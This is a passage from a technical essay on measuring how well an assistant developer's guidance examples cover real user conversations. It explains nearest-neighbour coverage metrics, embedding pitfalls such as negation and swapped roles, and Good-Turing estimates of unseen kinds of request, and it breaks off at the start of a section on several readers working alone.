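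A plot of coverage against the radius shows all of this at once, so a developer should publish the curve, or at least a few points on it. The average distance is less informative on its own. In the line example, the average is 1.9, although four of the five conversations are within 1.5 of an example. The conversation at 10 contributes 1.2 of that average.

The individual distances are at least as useful as the summary figures. Sorting the conversations by distance produces a reading list that starts with the situations least like the examples. A long list needs clustering before anyone can use it, because 30 conversations about dying relatives may be scattered among thousands of requests for knitting patterns and spreadsheet formulas.

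### Letting the data set the radius

A fixed radius treats all subjects alike, even though conversations about code may be packed closely together while those about family life are spread out. Researchers who evaluate image generators face a similar problem when they measure whether a generator's pictures cover the full variety of a set of real ones, and they often set the radius from the data.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced a widely used version of recall. When it is applied to guidance, each example is the center of a ball whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest other example. Recall is the share of conversations inside at least one ball. In the line example with k = 1, the two examples are 2.5 apart, so both balls have a radius of 2.5. Together they contain every conversation except the one at 10, so recall is 4/5.

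Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, put the balls around the real items instead. Generators often produce strange pictures that resemble nothing else, and a strange picture gets a huge ball. Real data contains fewer such outliers. If Rₖ(x) is the distance from a conversation to its k-th nearest fellow conversation, their measure, which they simply call coverage, is

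nearest-neighbor coverage = (1 ÷ n) · Σᵢ 1[d(xᵢ) ≤ Rₖ(xᵢ)]

With k = 1, the conversations at 0, 1, 2 and 3 all have a radius of 1, because each has a neighbor 1 away. The conversation at 10 has a radius of 7. Coverage is 4/5, the same as recall, but the two measures leave out different conversations. The one at 0 now fails with an example 1.5 away, while the one at 10 passes with an example 6 away, because its radius is larger. The most isolated conversation therefore gets the most lenient test, which is the opposite of what a developer looking for unforeseen situations needs.

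Naeem and colleagues pair coverage with density, which asks how well the examples are placed in busy parts of the traffic. For m examples,

density = (1 ÷ (k · m)) · Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[‖eⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ Rₖ(xᵢ)]

Density counts how many conversations' balls each guidance example falls into. In the line example, each guidance example falls into two balls, so density is 2. Density can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a percentage.

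The table shows how two changes affect the measures. The first moves the example at 4 to −20, where there are no conversations. The second keeps both original examples and adds a third at 10.

| Measure | Examples at 1.5 and 4 | Examples at 1.5 and −20 | Examples at 1.5, 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest example | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Fixed-radius coverage (r = 1) | 3/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
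| Recall (k = 1) | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Nearest-neighbor coverage (k = 1) | 4/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Density (k = 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Recall rises to 100 percent when an example moves somewhere useless, because the two examples are now 21.5 apart and their balls contain the whole line. Nearest-neighbor coverage responds correctly to that change but doesn't rise with the new example at 10, because that conversation already counted as covered. Only the average distance and fixed-radius coverage respond correctly to both changes.

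### Why direction matters with only 40 examples

Recall is the riskiest of these measures for guidance. If a policy team picks 40 examples from very different subjects, the examples will lie far apart, which makes the balls large and recall high. But if the developer duplicates the example at 1.5, both copies get balls of radius zero, and recall drops from 4/5 to 2/5 even though the developer removed nothing.

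Measuring in the other direction, from each example to its nearest conversation, shows whether the examples resemble what users really ask. With 10,000 conversations to choose from, most examples will have a fairly close match. In the line example, the average distance in this direction is 0.75, because no example needs to be near the conversation at 10. The average distance can therefore be small even when the guidance has large gaps.

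Nearest-neighbor coverage runs in the right direction but depends heavily on the number of examples. Naeem and colleagues worked out its expected value when both sets come from the same source. For n conversations and m examples, it is

1 − [(n − 1) · … · (n − k)] ÷ [(m + n − 1) · … · (m + n − k)]

They recommend 10,000 items on each side and k = 5, which gives an expected score of about 97 percent. With 10,000 conversations and 40 examples, the same formula gives about 2 percent, so even 40 conversations drawn at random from the invented assistant's own traffic would appear to cover almost nothing. Comparing the 40 with 40 other conversations would raise the expected score to about 97 percent again, without any change in the guidance or the traffic.

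Increasing k doesn't solve the problem. Raising the expected score to 95 percent with all 10,000 conversations would require a k of about 720. Each conversation's ball would then contain about 7 percent of the traffic, and an example anywhere in the ball would count as close.

Using a fixed radius avoids this dependence on k, but the resulting coverage figure still needs a baseline. The developer can draw 40 random conversations, treat them as the examples, and compute their fixed-radius coverage of the rest. Repeating this a hundred times gives a typical range. If random sets cover 35 percent of traffic and the real examples cover 20 percent, the policy team has given up 15 percentage points of coverage by choosing difficult cases. That choice may well be sensible, but the team should know how much it reduces coverage.

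Removing one example at a time shows how much each contributes to coverage. In the line example with a radius of 1, removing the guidance example at 1.5 loses coverage of two conversations, and removing the one at 4 loses coverage of one. If removing an example changes nothing, it has a near-duplicate or no traffic nearby.

Near-duplicates are common in test sets. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) found clusters of prompts in every benchmark they examined. On the four sets of attack prompts they studied in detail, the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. With that much repetition, forty guidance examples would amount to about 7 to 31 independent ones. The comparison is loose, because the paper is about correcting estimates of how often models succeed, not measuring coverage.

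### Failed checks and proposed repairs

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of these measures on simple artificial data for which they knew roughly the right answer. All the measures failed many checks. Of 30 pass-or-fail checks, nearest-neighbor coverage passed 13 and the 2019 version of recall passed 9.

Räisä and colleagues created two sets of points that were completely separate in one dimension and identical in many others, and no measure detected the difference properly. They suspect that the many identical dimensions mask the one that differs. This failure matters particularly for guidance because requests for guidance often differ in only one important respect. For example, a question about how much paracetamol is safe could come from a nurse or from someone who has just mentioned wanting to die, and most of the text might be the same.

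Every measure also changed with the size of the dataset, in many cases even at around 10,000 points. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, but that they can help decide which of two generators is better if the user checks that the known failures don't apply. They defend the use of simple artificial data on the grounds that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones.

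In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to give scores an absolute meaning. Their Clipped Coverage metric counts the generated items within each real item's ball, caps each count at k, and rescales the result so that a set scoring 0.4 does as well as a mixture of 40 percent good items and 60 percent useless ones. When they gradually replaced real photographs with noise, only Clipped Coverage fell in a straight line. The best generators for one well-known collection of small photographs scored only about 0.4.

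The rescaling would make up for having only 40 examples, but the score would be fragile. With k = 5, a random set of 40 conversations would score about 0.4 percent before rescaling, which the method then rescales to 100. The entire score would depend on roughly 200 cases of an example falling into some conversation's ball. The scale also sets the wrong goal for guidance, since a perfect score means that the examples look like a random draw from traffic.

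Clipped Coverage doesn't limit the size of the balls either, so the conversation at 10 would still count. Salvy and colleagues limit them in Clipped Density, where no ball can have a radius above the median. A developer could apply the same limit to coverage. The median radius in the line example is 1, so the conversation at 10 would no longer count and coverage would be 3/5, as with the fixed radius.

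Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, argue that the balls themselves are the problem. They drew one set of points as a pentagon and another as a larger, rotated pentagon with an extra point in the center. The two sets are clearly different, yet recall and nearest-neighbor coverage were both 100 percent. With real photographs and a modern generator, coverage was 50 percent at k = 1, 88 percent at k = 3 and 97 percent at k = 5. Coverage is hard to use as evidence when its value for the same data can range from half to nearly all depending on k, which has no obviously correct setting.

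They propose the Chamfer distance, which comes from the comparison of three-dimensional shapes. In the direction that measures coverage, with one neighbor, it is

(1 ÷ n) · Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − eⱼ‖

The Chamfer distance is the average distance to the nearest example, or 1.9 on the line. It changed only from 10.65 to 11.56 when Vashist and colleagues raised the number of neighbors from one to five. It rose from 10.09 to 12.99 when they removed 900 of 1,000 kinds of object from a set of photographs while keeping the number of pictures the same. Recall also reflected this change. But when they kept all 1,000 kinds and gave 90 percent of the pictures to 100 of them, recall rose slightly, wrongly indicating a more varied set, while the Chamfer distance correctly got worse.

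The Chamfer distance has no natural scale, so a value of 10.65 is meaningful only when compared with another value from the same embedding model. The comparison can show that a new set of examples is closer to the traffic than the old one, but not what share of the traffic either set covers. A few very distant conversations can also account for most of the distance.

All three groups were evaluating generators, mostly with images or artificial data, and had hundreds or thousands of items on each side, so their exact scores are of little use for judging 40 short texts. The geometry still applies, because checking whether a point lies within a given radius works the same way for conversations as for images. For guidance examples, it seems best to use fixed-radius coverage as the main measure, report the average and median distance beside it, and avoid radii that are larger for more isolated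 points.

### Red-team benchmarks and ordinary requests

A low similarity between test examples and real conversations can mislead, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows. The paper compares 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with AdvBench and HarmBench, two public test sets for checking whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Kaur measured similarity with embeddings and with TF-IDF, an older method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among the benchmark prompts, but only about 0.056 between those prompts and the users' queries. The two methods agreed closely. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so combining them would not represent ordinary use.

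The gap between 0.18 and 0.056 is probably less dramatic than it looks. Kaur averaged over all pairs, and ordinary queries range from recipes to debugging, so two random queries will usually have little in common either. A benchmark could contain a close match for every query and still have a low average similarity to them, because each query would resemble one prompt and differ from the rest. Measuring the distance from each query to its nearest example avoids this problem.

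Kaur cautions that the result covers only part of what a deployed model receives, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary conversations. Deployed models also receive deliberate attacks, disguised requests and role-play meant to get around safeguards. A benchmark far from ordinary queries could be close to these, which is what its designers want. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none.

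The invented assistant's nine misuse examples raise the same issue, because they may be far from 9,990 of the conversations and very close to the ten that involve suspected misuse. They would barely change the overall coverage figure, so the developer should also calculate distances separately for each kind of traffic that matters and sample extra conversations from the rare kinds.

### Setting the radius with human judgments

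A radius copied from another project is close to meaningless, because the same cosine can correspond to very different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one model and 0.189 with another. Depending on the model, between 17.5 and 84.5 percent of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, while people rated 24.5 percent of them at 0.8 or above.

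The models agreed much better about which pairs were more similar than others. Tacheny therefore left the embeddings alone and fitted a curve for each model that converts its cosines into human ratings. The simplest version is

g(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a · s + b)))

where s is the cosine and a and b are chosen to fit pairs that people have rated. The curve only rises, so it never changes which of two pairs is closer. Without it, between 29 and 73 percent of the pairs above 0.8 were ones that people also rated that highly, depending on the model. With it, the range was 80 to 85 percent.

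The curves didn't transfer to two other datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. Tacheny suspects the instructions were the reason, because people had rated similarity in one dataset and relatedness in the others. A developer therefore can't reuse a curve fitted to general sentence pairs. The raters have to answer a question about coverage, such as whether the example would help someone decide how to reply to the conversation.

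For the invented assistant, the developer could pair every conversation with its nearest example, sort the pairs into bands by cosine similarity, and have two people judge 100 pairs from each band. The judges should work from conversations that users have agreed to share, or from summaries with private details removed. Suppose they settle their disagreements and reach these results.

| Cosine with nearest example | Conversations in the sample | Judged relevant out of 100 | Estimated number with a relevant example |
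|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 300 | 92 | 276 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,200 | 74 | 888 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3,500 | 41 | 1,435 |
| Below 0.7 | 5,000 | 6 | 300 |

A limit of 0.8 gives coverage of 15 percent, and the nearest example is relevant in about 78 percent of the matched conversations. A limit of 0.7 gives coverage of 50 percent, but only about 52 percent of the matches are relevant. The last column can be used to estimate coverage without choosing a limit. It adds up to 2,899, so the nearest example is relevant for about 29 percent of conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points due to the small number of judged pairs.

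A program still needs a minimum cosine to mark individual conversations as matched. A reasonable choice is the cosine at which the judges consider half of the examples relevant. If the developer fits the curve above to the yes-or-no judgments, that point is s = −b ÷ a. Relevance is only a first filter, since a relevant example may not be enough to decide the case.

The developer should check the limit on pairs from a different month before relying on it. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses a fixed cosine limit to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One attempted fix, which also took shared wording into account, was 75 percent accurate on the texts used to build it and 53 percent accurate on texts from a separate writing session, where guessing would have scored 50 percent.

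### What embeddings blur

Human judgments can correct an embedding model's scale, but they can't restore differences that the embeddings barely capture. Four kinds of difference are especially important for guidance.

Negation is the best-known change in meaning that embedding similarity can miss. Frias tested a tool meant to flag instructions whose meaning changed during rewriting. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, and the altered version was to administer it. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the tool flagged only pairs below 0.60. It missed all 56 altered instructions in the test. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes negation as an unsolved problem for embedding models, and tries to reduce it by training them further on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

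Embedding models may miss other changes of meaning more often than negation. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models in many languages on sentences with one small change of meaning. Every model failed on some of them, but negation was the easiest change to detect. Models had more trouble when a word was replaced with its opposite or a more general term, or when two people in the sentence swapped roles.

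Swapped roles are the most similar of these to the problem of who is asking. "A landlord wants to evict a tenant" and "a tenant wants to evict a landlord" contain the same words. A guidance example about helping a worried parent read a teenager's messages could likewise seem close to a request from a jealous partner. The evidence is indirect, because swapping roles in a sentence is different from changing the user. But the developer can reduce the risk by having the summaries state who is asking, if the conversation shows it, and comparing that facet separately.

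A very small change in wording can change the stakes. In Frias's tests, the tool did worst on instructions that had been weakened from "must" to "should" and on those with a changed quantity or unit. In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction was closer to the original than every faithful rewrite was. An embedding model may therefore place a question about 5 milligrams of a drug at almost the same point as one about 50 milligrams. The test sets were small, with only 15 faithful rewrites between them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

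Text length can affect cosine similarity even when the content stays the same. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. With one popular embedding model, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, but with another it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes most of the closeness between embeddings of long texts to changes of topic within them rather than length itself. Either way, cosine is a poor way to compare a long conversation with a short guidance example, which is another reason to embed summaries of similar length and to split conversations that cover several topics.

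Changes in length can also create a false trend. An earlier study by Liu found that conservative users' comments became more alike after December 2022, compared with those of liberal users. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in what people were writing. The replacements still reproduced 81 percent of the difference. A developer who sees coverage rise from one month to the next can run the same check by replacing each conversation with a random one of similar length from the whole year. If coverage still rises, the cause may just be that users are writing longer or shorter messages.

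Some of these errors understate coverage. Two requests that call for the same reply but are worded very differently can look far apart, which makes a matched situation seem unmatched. Someone will notice this mistake because the conversation goes on the reading list. A conversation that wrongly appears close to an example is left off the list, so the developer should also read a random selection of the matched conversations.

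### Comparing embedding models

Developers can choose between embedding models by testing them on pairs of texts, but the obvious test, which compares reversed instructions with restated ones, mostly measures shared wording. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and restate it by changing nearly all of them. In his texts, reversals shared about 72 percent of their words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6 percent. When he compared these two groups, models nearly always placed the reversals closer to the original. In 13 of 18 tests, every reversal was closer than every restatement. This result could be misread as showing that embeddings can't represent negation at all.

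Frias then wrote four variants of each original, combining the same or the opposite meaning with similar or different wording. He scored nine configurations of embedding models by how often they placed a pair with the same meaning closer together than a pair with opposite meanings, when both pairs shared a similar amount of wording. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the model in the audited tool did no better than chance. The two strongest models scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling variants with the opposite meaning from paraphrases when both were worded much like the original.

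The test used only 80 pairs, labeled by one person, so it can separate good models from bad ones but not rank similar ones. It also doesn't show that a better model makes a fixed limit safe. When Frias put one of the two strongest models into the audited tool, the tool still did no better than chance on natural text, where similarity in wording conflicts with similarity in meaning.

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing how far a model moves a sentence's embedding when the sentence is negated with how far it moves it after a harmless change. It also finds clear differences between models.

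The invented assistant's developer could write the same four variants for 20 of the guidance examples. For the tobacco business plan, a variant with similar wording and a different answer might be a request for a plan to sell cigarettes to schoolchildren. One with different wording and the same answer might be a request for help setting up a small cigar factory. The pairs should also include changes in who is asking and in what could go wrong, since a model that handles negation well may still miss those changes.

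No model will get every pair right, and even good ones give different results. In Tacheny's study, any two models ordered 8 to 15 percent of comparisons in opposite ways. The developer can therefore calculate coverage with the two models that did best and read the conversations that only one of them places near an example.

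## Estimating what the traffic sample has not shown

Category counts and embedding distances describe only the 10,000 conversations that the invented assistant's developer sampled. Users also bring situations that the sample doesn't include. The developer can't label those situations or measure how far they are from a guidance example, but can estimate how much of the traffic they make up.

The developer first has to decide when two conversations are of the same kind, for example when they ask for the same task and require the same decision from the assistant. Under that rule, the 30 conversations about a dying relative are one kind, seen 30 times. Another 300 kinds appear exactly once, and 100 appear exactly twice. The missing mass is the share of traffic that belongs to kinds that don't appear in the sample.

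### The chance that the next conversation is new

Alan Turing worked out how to estimate missing mass while breaking German codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published the method, known as Good-Turing estimation, in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple explanation of why it works, but that Good forgot the details and nobody has recovered them. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) retells an intuitive argument that Good offered later.

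Applied to conversations, it goes like this. The developer draws one more conversation at random, which makes 10,001. If the extra conversation is of a new kind, it must be the only one of its kind among the 10,001. The order of drawing doesn't matter, so each of the 10,001 was equally likely to come last. The chance that the last one is new is therefore the number of one-of-a-kind conversations divided by 10,001. One extra conversation barely changes that number, so the developer can use the original sample:

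missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once (singletons) and n is the number of conversations. For the invented assistant, the estimate is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3 percent. If the assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, roughly 300,000 of them belong to kinds that the developer has never seen.

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses a smaller example in which an observer has seen six zebras, three elephants and one lion. One sighting in ten was of a species seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is 1 in 10.

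Algebra gives the same result as Good's argument. A kind that makes up a share p of traffic appears exactly once in n conversations with probability n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which *On species richness and rarefaction* shows is the expected missing mass after n − 1 conversations. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample with one fewer conversation.

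For a single sample, Chang and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval that also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

f₁ ÷ n ± 1.96 · √(f₁ + 2 · f₂) ÷ n

For the invented assistant, the interval is 3 percent plus or minus 0.44 percentage points. This kind of interval generally did well in Chang and colleagues' simulations, although they use a different formula when f₁ + 2 · f₂ is below 4.

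The formula is an approximation for large samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an older guarantee that holds however the traffic divides into kinds. With 95 percent probability, the error is at most

1 ÷ n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 ÷ n)

With 10,000 conversations, the guaranteed margin is about 5.1 points, so the guarantee is only that the missing mass is below 8.1 percent. Reducing the margin to 0.44 points would take about 1.3 million conversations. The narrower interval is probably good enough for deciding whether to draw a larger sample, but a developer who publishes it should say that it is approximate.

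### How many kinds are missing

Three percent of traffic could consist of a few hundred unseen kinds or many thousands. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) derives this bound from Good-Turing estimates.

If the developer draws one more conversation and it belongs to a kind seen once before, that kind has now appeared twice. By the same argument as before, the kinds seen exactly once make up about 2 · f₂ ÷ n of the traffic. For the invented assistant, that is 2 percent, divided among 300 kinds, or about 0.0067 percent each. Kinds that never appeared should on average be no more common than kinds that appeared once. It therefore takes at least 3 ÷ 0.0067, or about 450, of them to make up the missing 3 percent. In general,

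number of unseen kinds ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 · f₂)

and 300² ÷ 200 is exactly 450. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 330 to 614.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in the minimum, and the true number could be much higher. The minimum is close to the true number if the rarest kinds are all about equally rare, which seems unlikely for an assistant that people can ask anything. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested Chao's formula and many others on nine simulated populations with 10,000 species each. Chao's was among the more accurate of the formulas that don't require the population's size. But its estimates were far too low when the population contained many rare species of differing rarity, or when the sample contained only 1 to 5 percent of the individuals. The invented assistant's sample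 contains 0.1 percent of one day's conversations.

Sometimes the developer also knows the maximum number of kinds. If kinds are combinations of fixed attributes, such as the nine topics, four wants and three affected parties from the category comparison, there can be only 108. Eren, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Richness of a Population*, also had a known maximum for prehistoric stone tools, which by coincidence they sorted into 108 possible classes too. For one site, the usual interval for the number of classes extended to 241. Their corrected method lowered the upper end to 104.

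### When one particular situation never appears

A developer may also worry about one situation in particular, such as a user asking the assistant to play a parent who has died, and find no case of it in the sample. If its true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n · p). That chance falls to 5 percent when n · p is about 3. At 95 percent confidence, the rate is therefore at most

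3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03 percent, so a service with 10 million conversations a day could receive 3,000 such requests daily without any appearing in the sample. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation has a similar floor, at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, but the limit is much weaker. The invented assistant's sample contains about 100 conversations in Portuguese. If none of them comes from a person in crisis, up to 3 percent of the Portuguese conversations in the full traffic could still come from people in crisis.

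*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked before trusting a count of zero. If a labeling model recognizes only half of the requests to play a dead parent, the sample effectively shrinks to 5,000 conversations for this purpose, and the limit doubles to 0.06 percent, or 6,000 requests a day.

### Estimating missing mass from distances

The developer can use distances between embeddings instead of sorting conversations into kinds. Maurer defines the missing mass at radius r as the chance that the next item lies farther than r from everything in the sample. The estimate is the share of sampled items that lie farther than r from all the others.

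For the five conversations at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, a radius of 1 leaves only the one at 10 isolated, so the estimate is 20 percent. The estimate rises to 100 percent with a radius of 0.5, which leaves all five isolated, and falls to zero with a radius of 7. As with fixed-radius coverage, the developer should publish the result for several radii. Maurer proved that the root-mean-square error for n conversations is at most √(7 ÷ n), or about 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 conversations.

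In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) estimates how much traffic lies near a value that appeared exactly k times in the sample. With k = 1, this would show a developer how much of the traffic resembles situations that the sample contains only once. The method removes each conversation in turn and checks whether it lies near a value that appears exactly k times among the rest. Yi proved that the worst-case error grows no faster with overlapping neighborhoods than with separate kinds. For k = 1 and 10,000 conversations, the root-mean-square error is at most about 4.9 percentage points.

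The proof requires independent draws and a definition of "near" that the developer fixed in advance. If the developer tries several radii on the sample and keeps the one with the most convenient result, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Blind-spot mass

A developer knows little more about a kind that appeared once than about one that never appeared. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose a measure that also counts kinds with only a few observations. If P(x) is the share of traffic that belongs to kind x, N(x) is the number of times it appears in the sample, and τ is the smallest number that counts as enough, then

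blind-spot mass = Σₓ P(x) · 1[N(x) < τ]

With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues also define a risk-weighted version, which multiplies each term by a weight for the seriousness of an error, much as in cost-weighted coverage. Their example uses data from a wearable sensor that recognizes movements, with a threshold of 150. Walking has 307 observations, which is above the threshold, so it contributes nothing. Forward falls have 122 observations (7.3 percent of the data) and a weight of 1, so they contribute 0.073. Climbing stairs has a slightly larger share but a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.048.

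Pal and colleagues studied two unrelated datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings of wrist movements and the other of 275 hospital admissions, which they sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. Their main result is that in both datasets, 94.9 percent of the mass was in states with fewer than five observations. They conclude that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning systems in use.

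The matching figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The threshold of five admissions is 1.8 percent of 275, so even a fairly common diagnosis could fall below it. The result means only about 14 of the 275 patients had a diagnosis that appeared at least five times. Pal and colleagues divided tilt and intensity more finely for the wrist movements than in the rest of their analysis.

They show the effect of finer divisions on a second set of 1,533 movement recordings. Blind-spot mass rose as they divided the same recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 states, much as splitting a category can lower traffic coverage. Two datasets can therefore agree because of how they were divided. The recordings also came from only two people, and each overlapped the next by half, so they were far from independent.

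Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but they compute P(x) from observed frequencies, as N(x) ÷ n. A state that never appeared therefore has a P(x) of zero and adds nothing to the sum. With τ = 1, the result is always zero, however much the sample missed.

Chang and colleagues' paper gives the formula needed to fix this. The Good-Turing estimate of the combined share of traffic from all kinds seen exactly r times is (r + 1) · fᵣ₊₁ ÷ n. The developer can add up these estimates for every r below the threshold. The table does this for the invented assistant, assuming that 50 kinds appear exactly three times.

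| Threshold τ | Kinds included | Blind-spot mass from observed frequencies | Blind-spot mass from Good-Turing estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never seen | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | Seen at most once | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | Seen at most twice | 5% | 6.5% |

Each corrected figure equals the uncorrected figure for the next threshold. The correction would therefore leave Pal and colleagues' 94.9 percent unchanged or raise it slightly. The choice of states matters much more than the correction.

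The threshold is also harder to interpret for guidance than for a sensor, because a model that recognizes falls has to learn from recordings of falls, while a written rule can determine how to handle a request that nobody has made before.

### How the assumptions fail for an assistant

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the conversations are independent draws from unchanging traffic and that the developer sorts them into kinds correctly. None of these assumptions fully holds for an assistant.

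Repeated conversations with the same person can hide missing mass. If the developer draws ten conversations from each of 1,000 users, one user might ask about the same unusual inheritance dispute in all ten, making it look like a well-represented kind. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that live in herds, and Chao and Colwell describe counting the traps or plots where a species turns up instead of the individual animals. The developer can similarly count the users who raised each kind, so the inheritance dispute counts once.

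The invented assistant's sample avoids the problem by taking one conversation per user. But the 3 percent then applies to a conversation with a randomly chosen user. If heavy users make more unusual requests than other people, the missing share of all conversations is higher than 3 percent.

Changes in traffic can make the estimate too low within weeks. Suppose a share s of next month's traffic comes from a new feature, and a share u of that traffic belongs to unseen kinds. If the rest stays as it was, the missing mass becomes

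(1 − s) · f₁ ÷ n + s · u

The missing mass would rise from 3 to 7.7 percent if the assistant gained the ability to make purchases, purchase tasks grew to 10 percent of traffic, and half of those tasks were of unseen kinds. The developer could not have predicted this rise from the old sample, which was drawn before anyone could ask for a purchase.

To detect such a change, the developer can draw 1,000 new conversations next month and count how many are of kinds absent from the original 10,000. If traffic has stayed the same, the count should be about 30, and chance alone would seldom push it above about 41. A count of 60 would suggest the estimate is out of date.

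The estimate, like a coverage figure, doesn't apply to products outside the sample. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use Chao's formula in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search has missed. They similarly caution that the result covers only what their sampling methods could still find.

Labeling errors affect singletons most. If a model describes two identical requests in different words, it may create a separate kind for each. Biologists who identify microbes by their DNA have a severe form of this problem, because a sequencing error can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao report that singletons, many of them false, can make up more than 60 percent of the apparent species in a sample.

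If half of the invented assistant's 300 singletons were errors of this sort, the missing mass would drop from 3 to 1.5 percent. The minimum number of unseen kinds would drop from 450 to about 113, because Chao's formula squares the number of singletons. Chiu and Chao replace the observed number of singletons with an estimate based on the numbers of species seen two, three and four times, which they assume are more reliable. More simply, the developer could compare each of the 300 singletons with the most similar kinds in the sample and merge any duplicates.

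Kinds that are too broad make the estimate too low. The nine categories from the earlier comparison each contain at least ten conversations, so f₁ and the estimated missing mass are both zero. Clusters from k-means can't reveal missing mass either, because the algorithm assigns every new conversation to an existing cluster.

Deleting small clusters for privacy before counting also removes every singleton. Schmitz and Rahmann warn of the same problem in studies of gut bacteria, where researchers often discard the rarest species as probable errors. The developer should therefore have a program count f₁ and f₂ inside the secure system, before the privacy rules remove anything.

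### Reading the kinds that appeared once

A random sample gives every conversation a chance of selection, whether its kind is common or rare. The matched share therefore already estimates coverage of all traffic, and the developer shouldn't subtract the missing mass from it. The missing mass does mean that the developer's list of gaps is incomplete. Even after dealing with every gap in the sample, the developer would not have examined the kinds of conversation that make up about 3 percent of traffic.

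We can't tell from the figure what the unseen kinds of request are or whether the guidance is enough to handle them. Many could be harmless variations on common requests, such as converting a knitting pattern for a garment that doesn't appear in the sample.

As a group, the 300 singletons resemble the traffic that a sample of this size misses, because each is a situation that was absent from the other 9,999 conversations. If the developer reads them and finds that the guidance leaves the right response open in 45, the Good-Turing argument implies that about 0.45 percent of traffic involves situations that the sample missed and the guidance doesn't settle. The developer still doesn't know which situations these are, but can judge whether it is worth collecting a larger sample to look for them.

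Singletons are a poor guide to very rare situations with very serious consequences. A situation that arises once in a million conversations would come up about ten times a day in this service, and a sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Risk weights don't solve this, because nobody can weight a situation nobody has thought of. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their search for better prompts, where a missing piece could have an unpredictably large effect. They tried to estimate how large these effects could get by fitting a curve to the biggest ones they had found, but the fit failed.

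## Testing whether a nearby example settles the case

Two users of the invented assistant ask whether they can take two ibuprofen tablets for a sore back. The second adds that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. In the nearest guidance example, a user asks the same question about a headache, and the recommended reply gives the dose on the packet without sending the user to a doctor. Both questions are close to the example, so both conversations count as matched. A reply like that is fine for the first user but dangerous for the second, because ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin.

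To find out how often a nearby example settles the case, a developer can have several readers apply the guidance separately, remove the examples to see whether the answers differ, and change one fact at a time until the example stops helping.

### Several readers working alone

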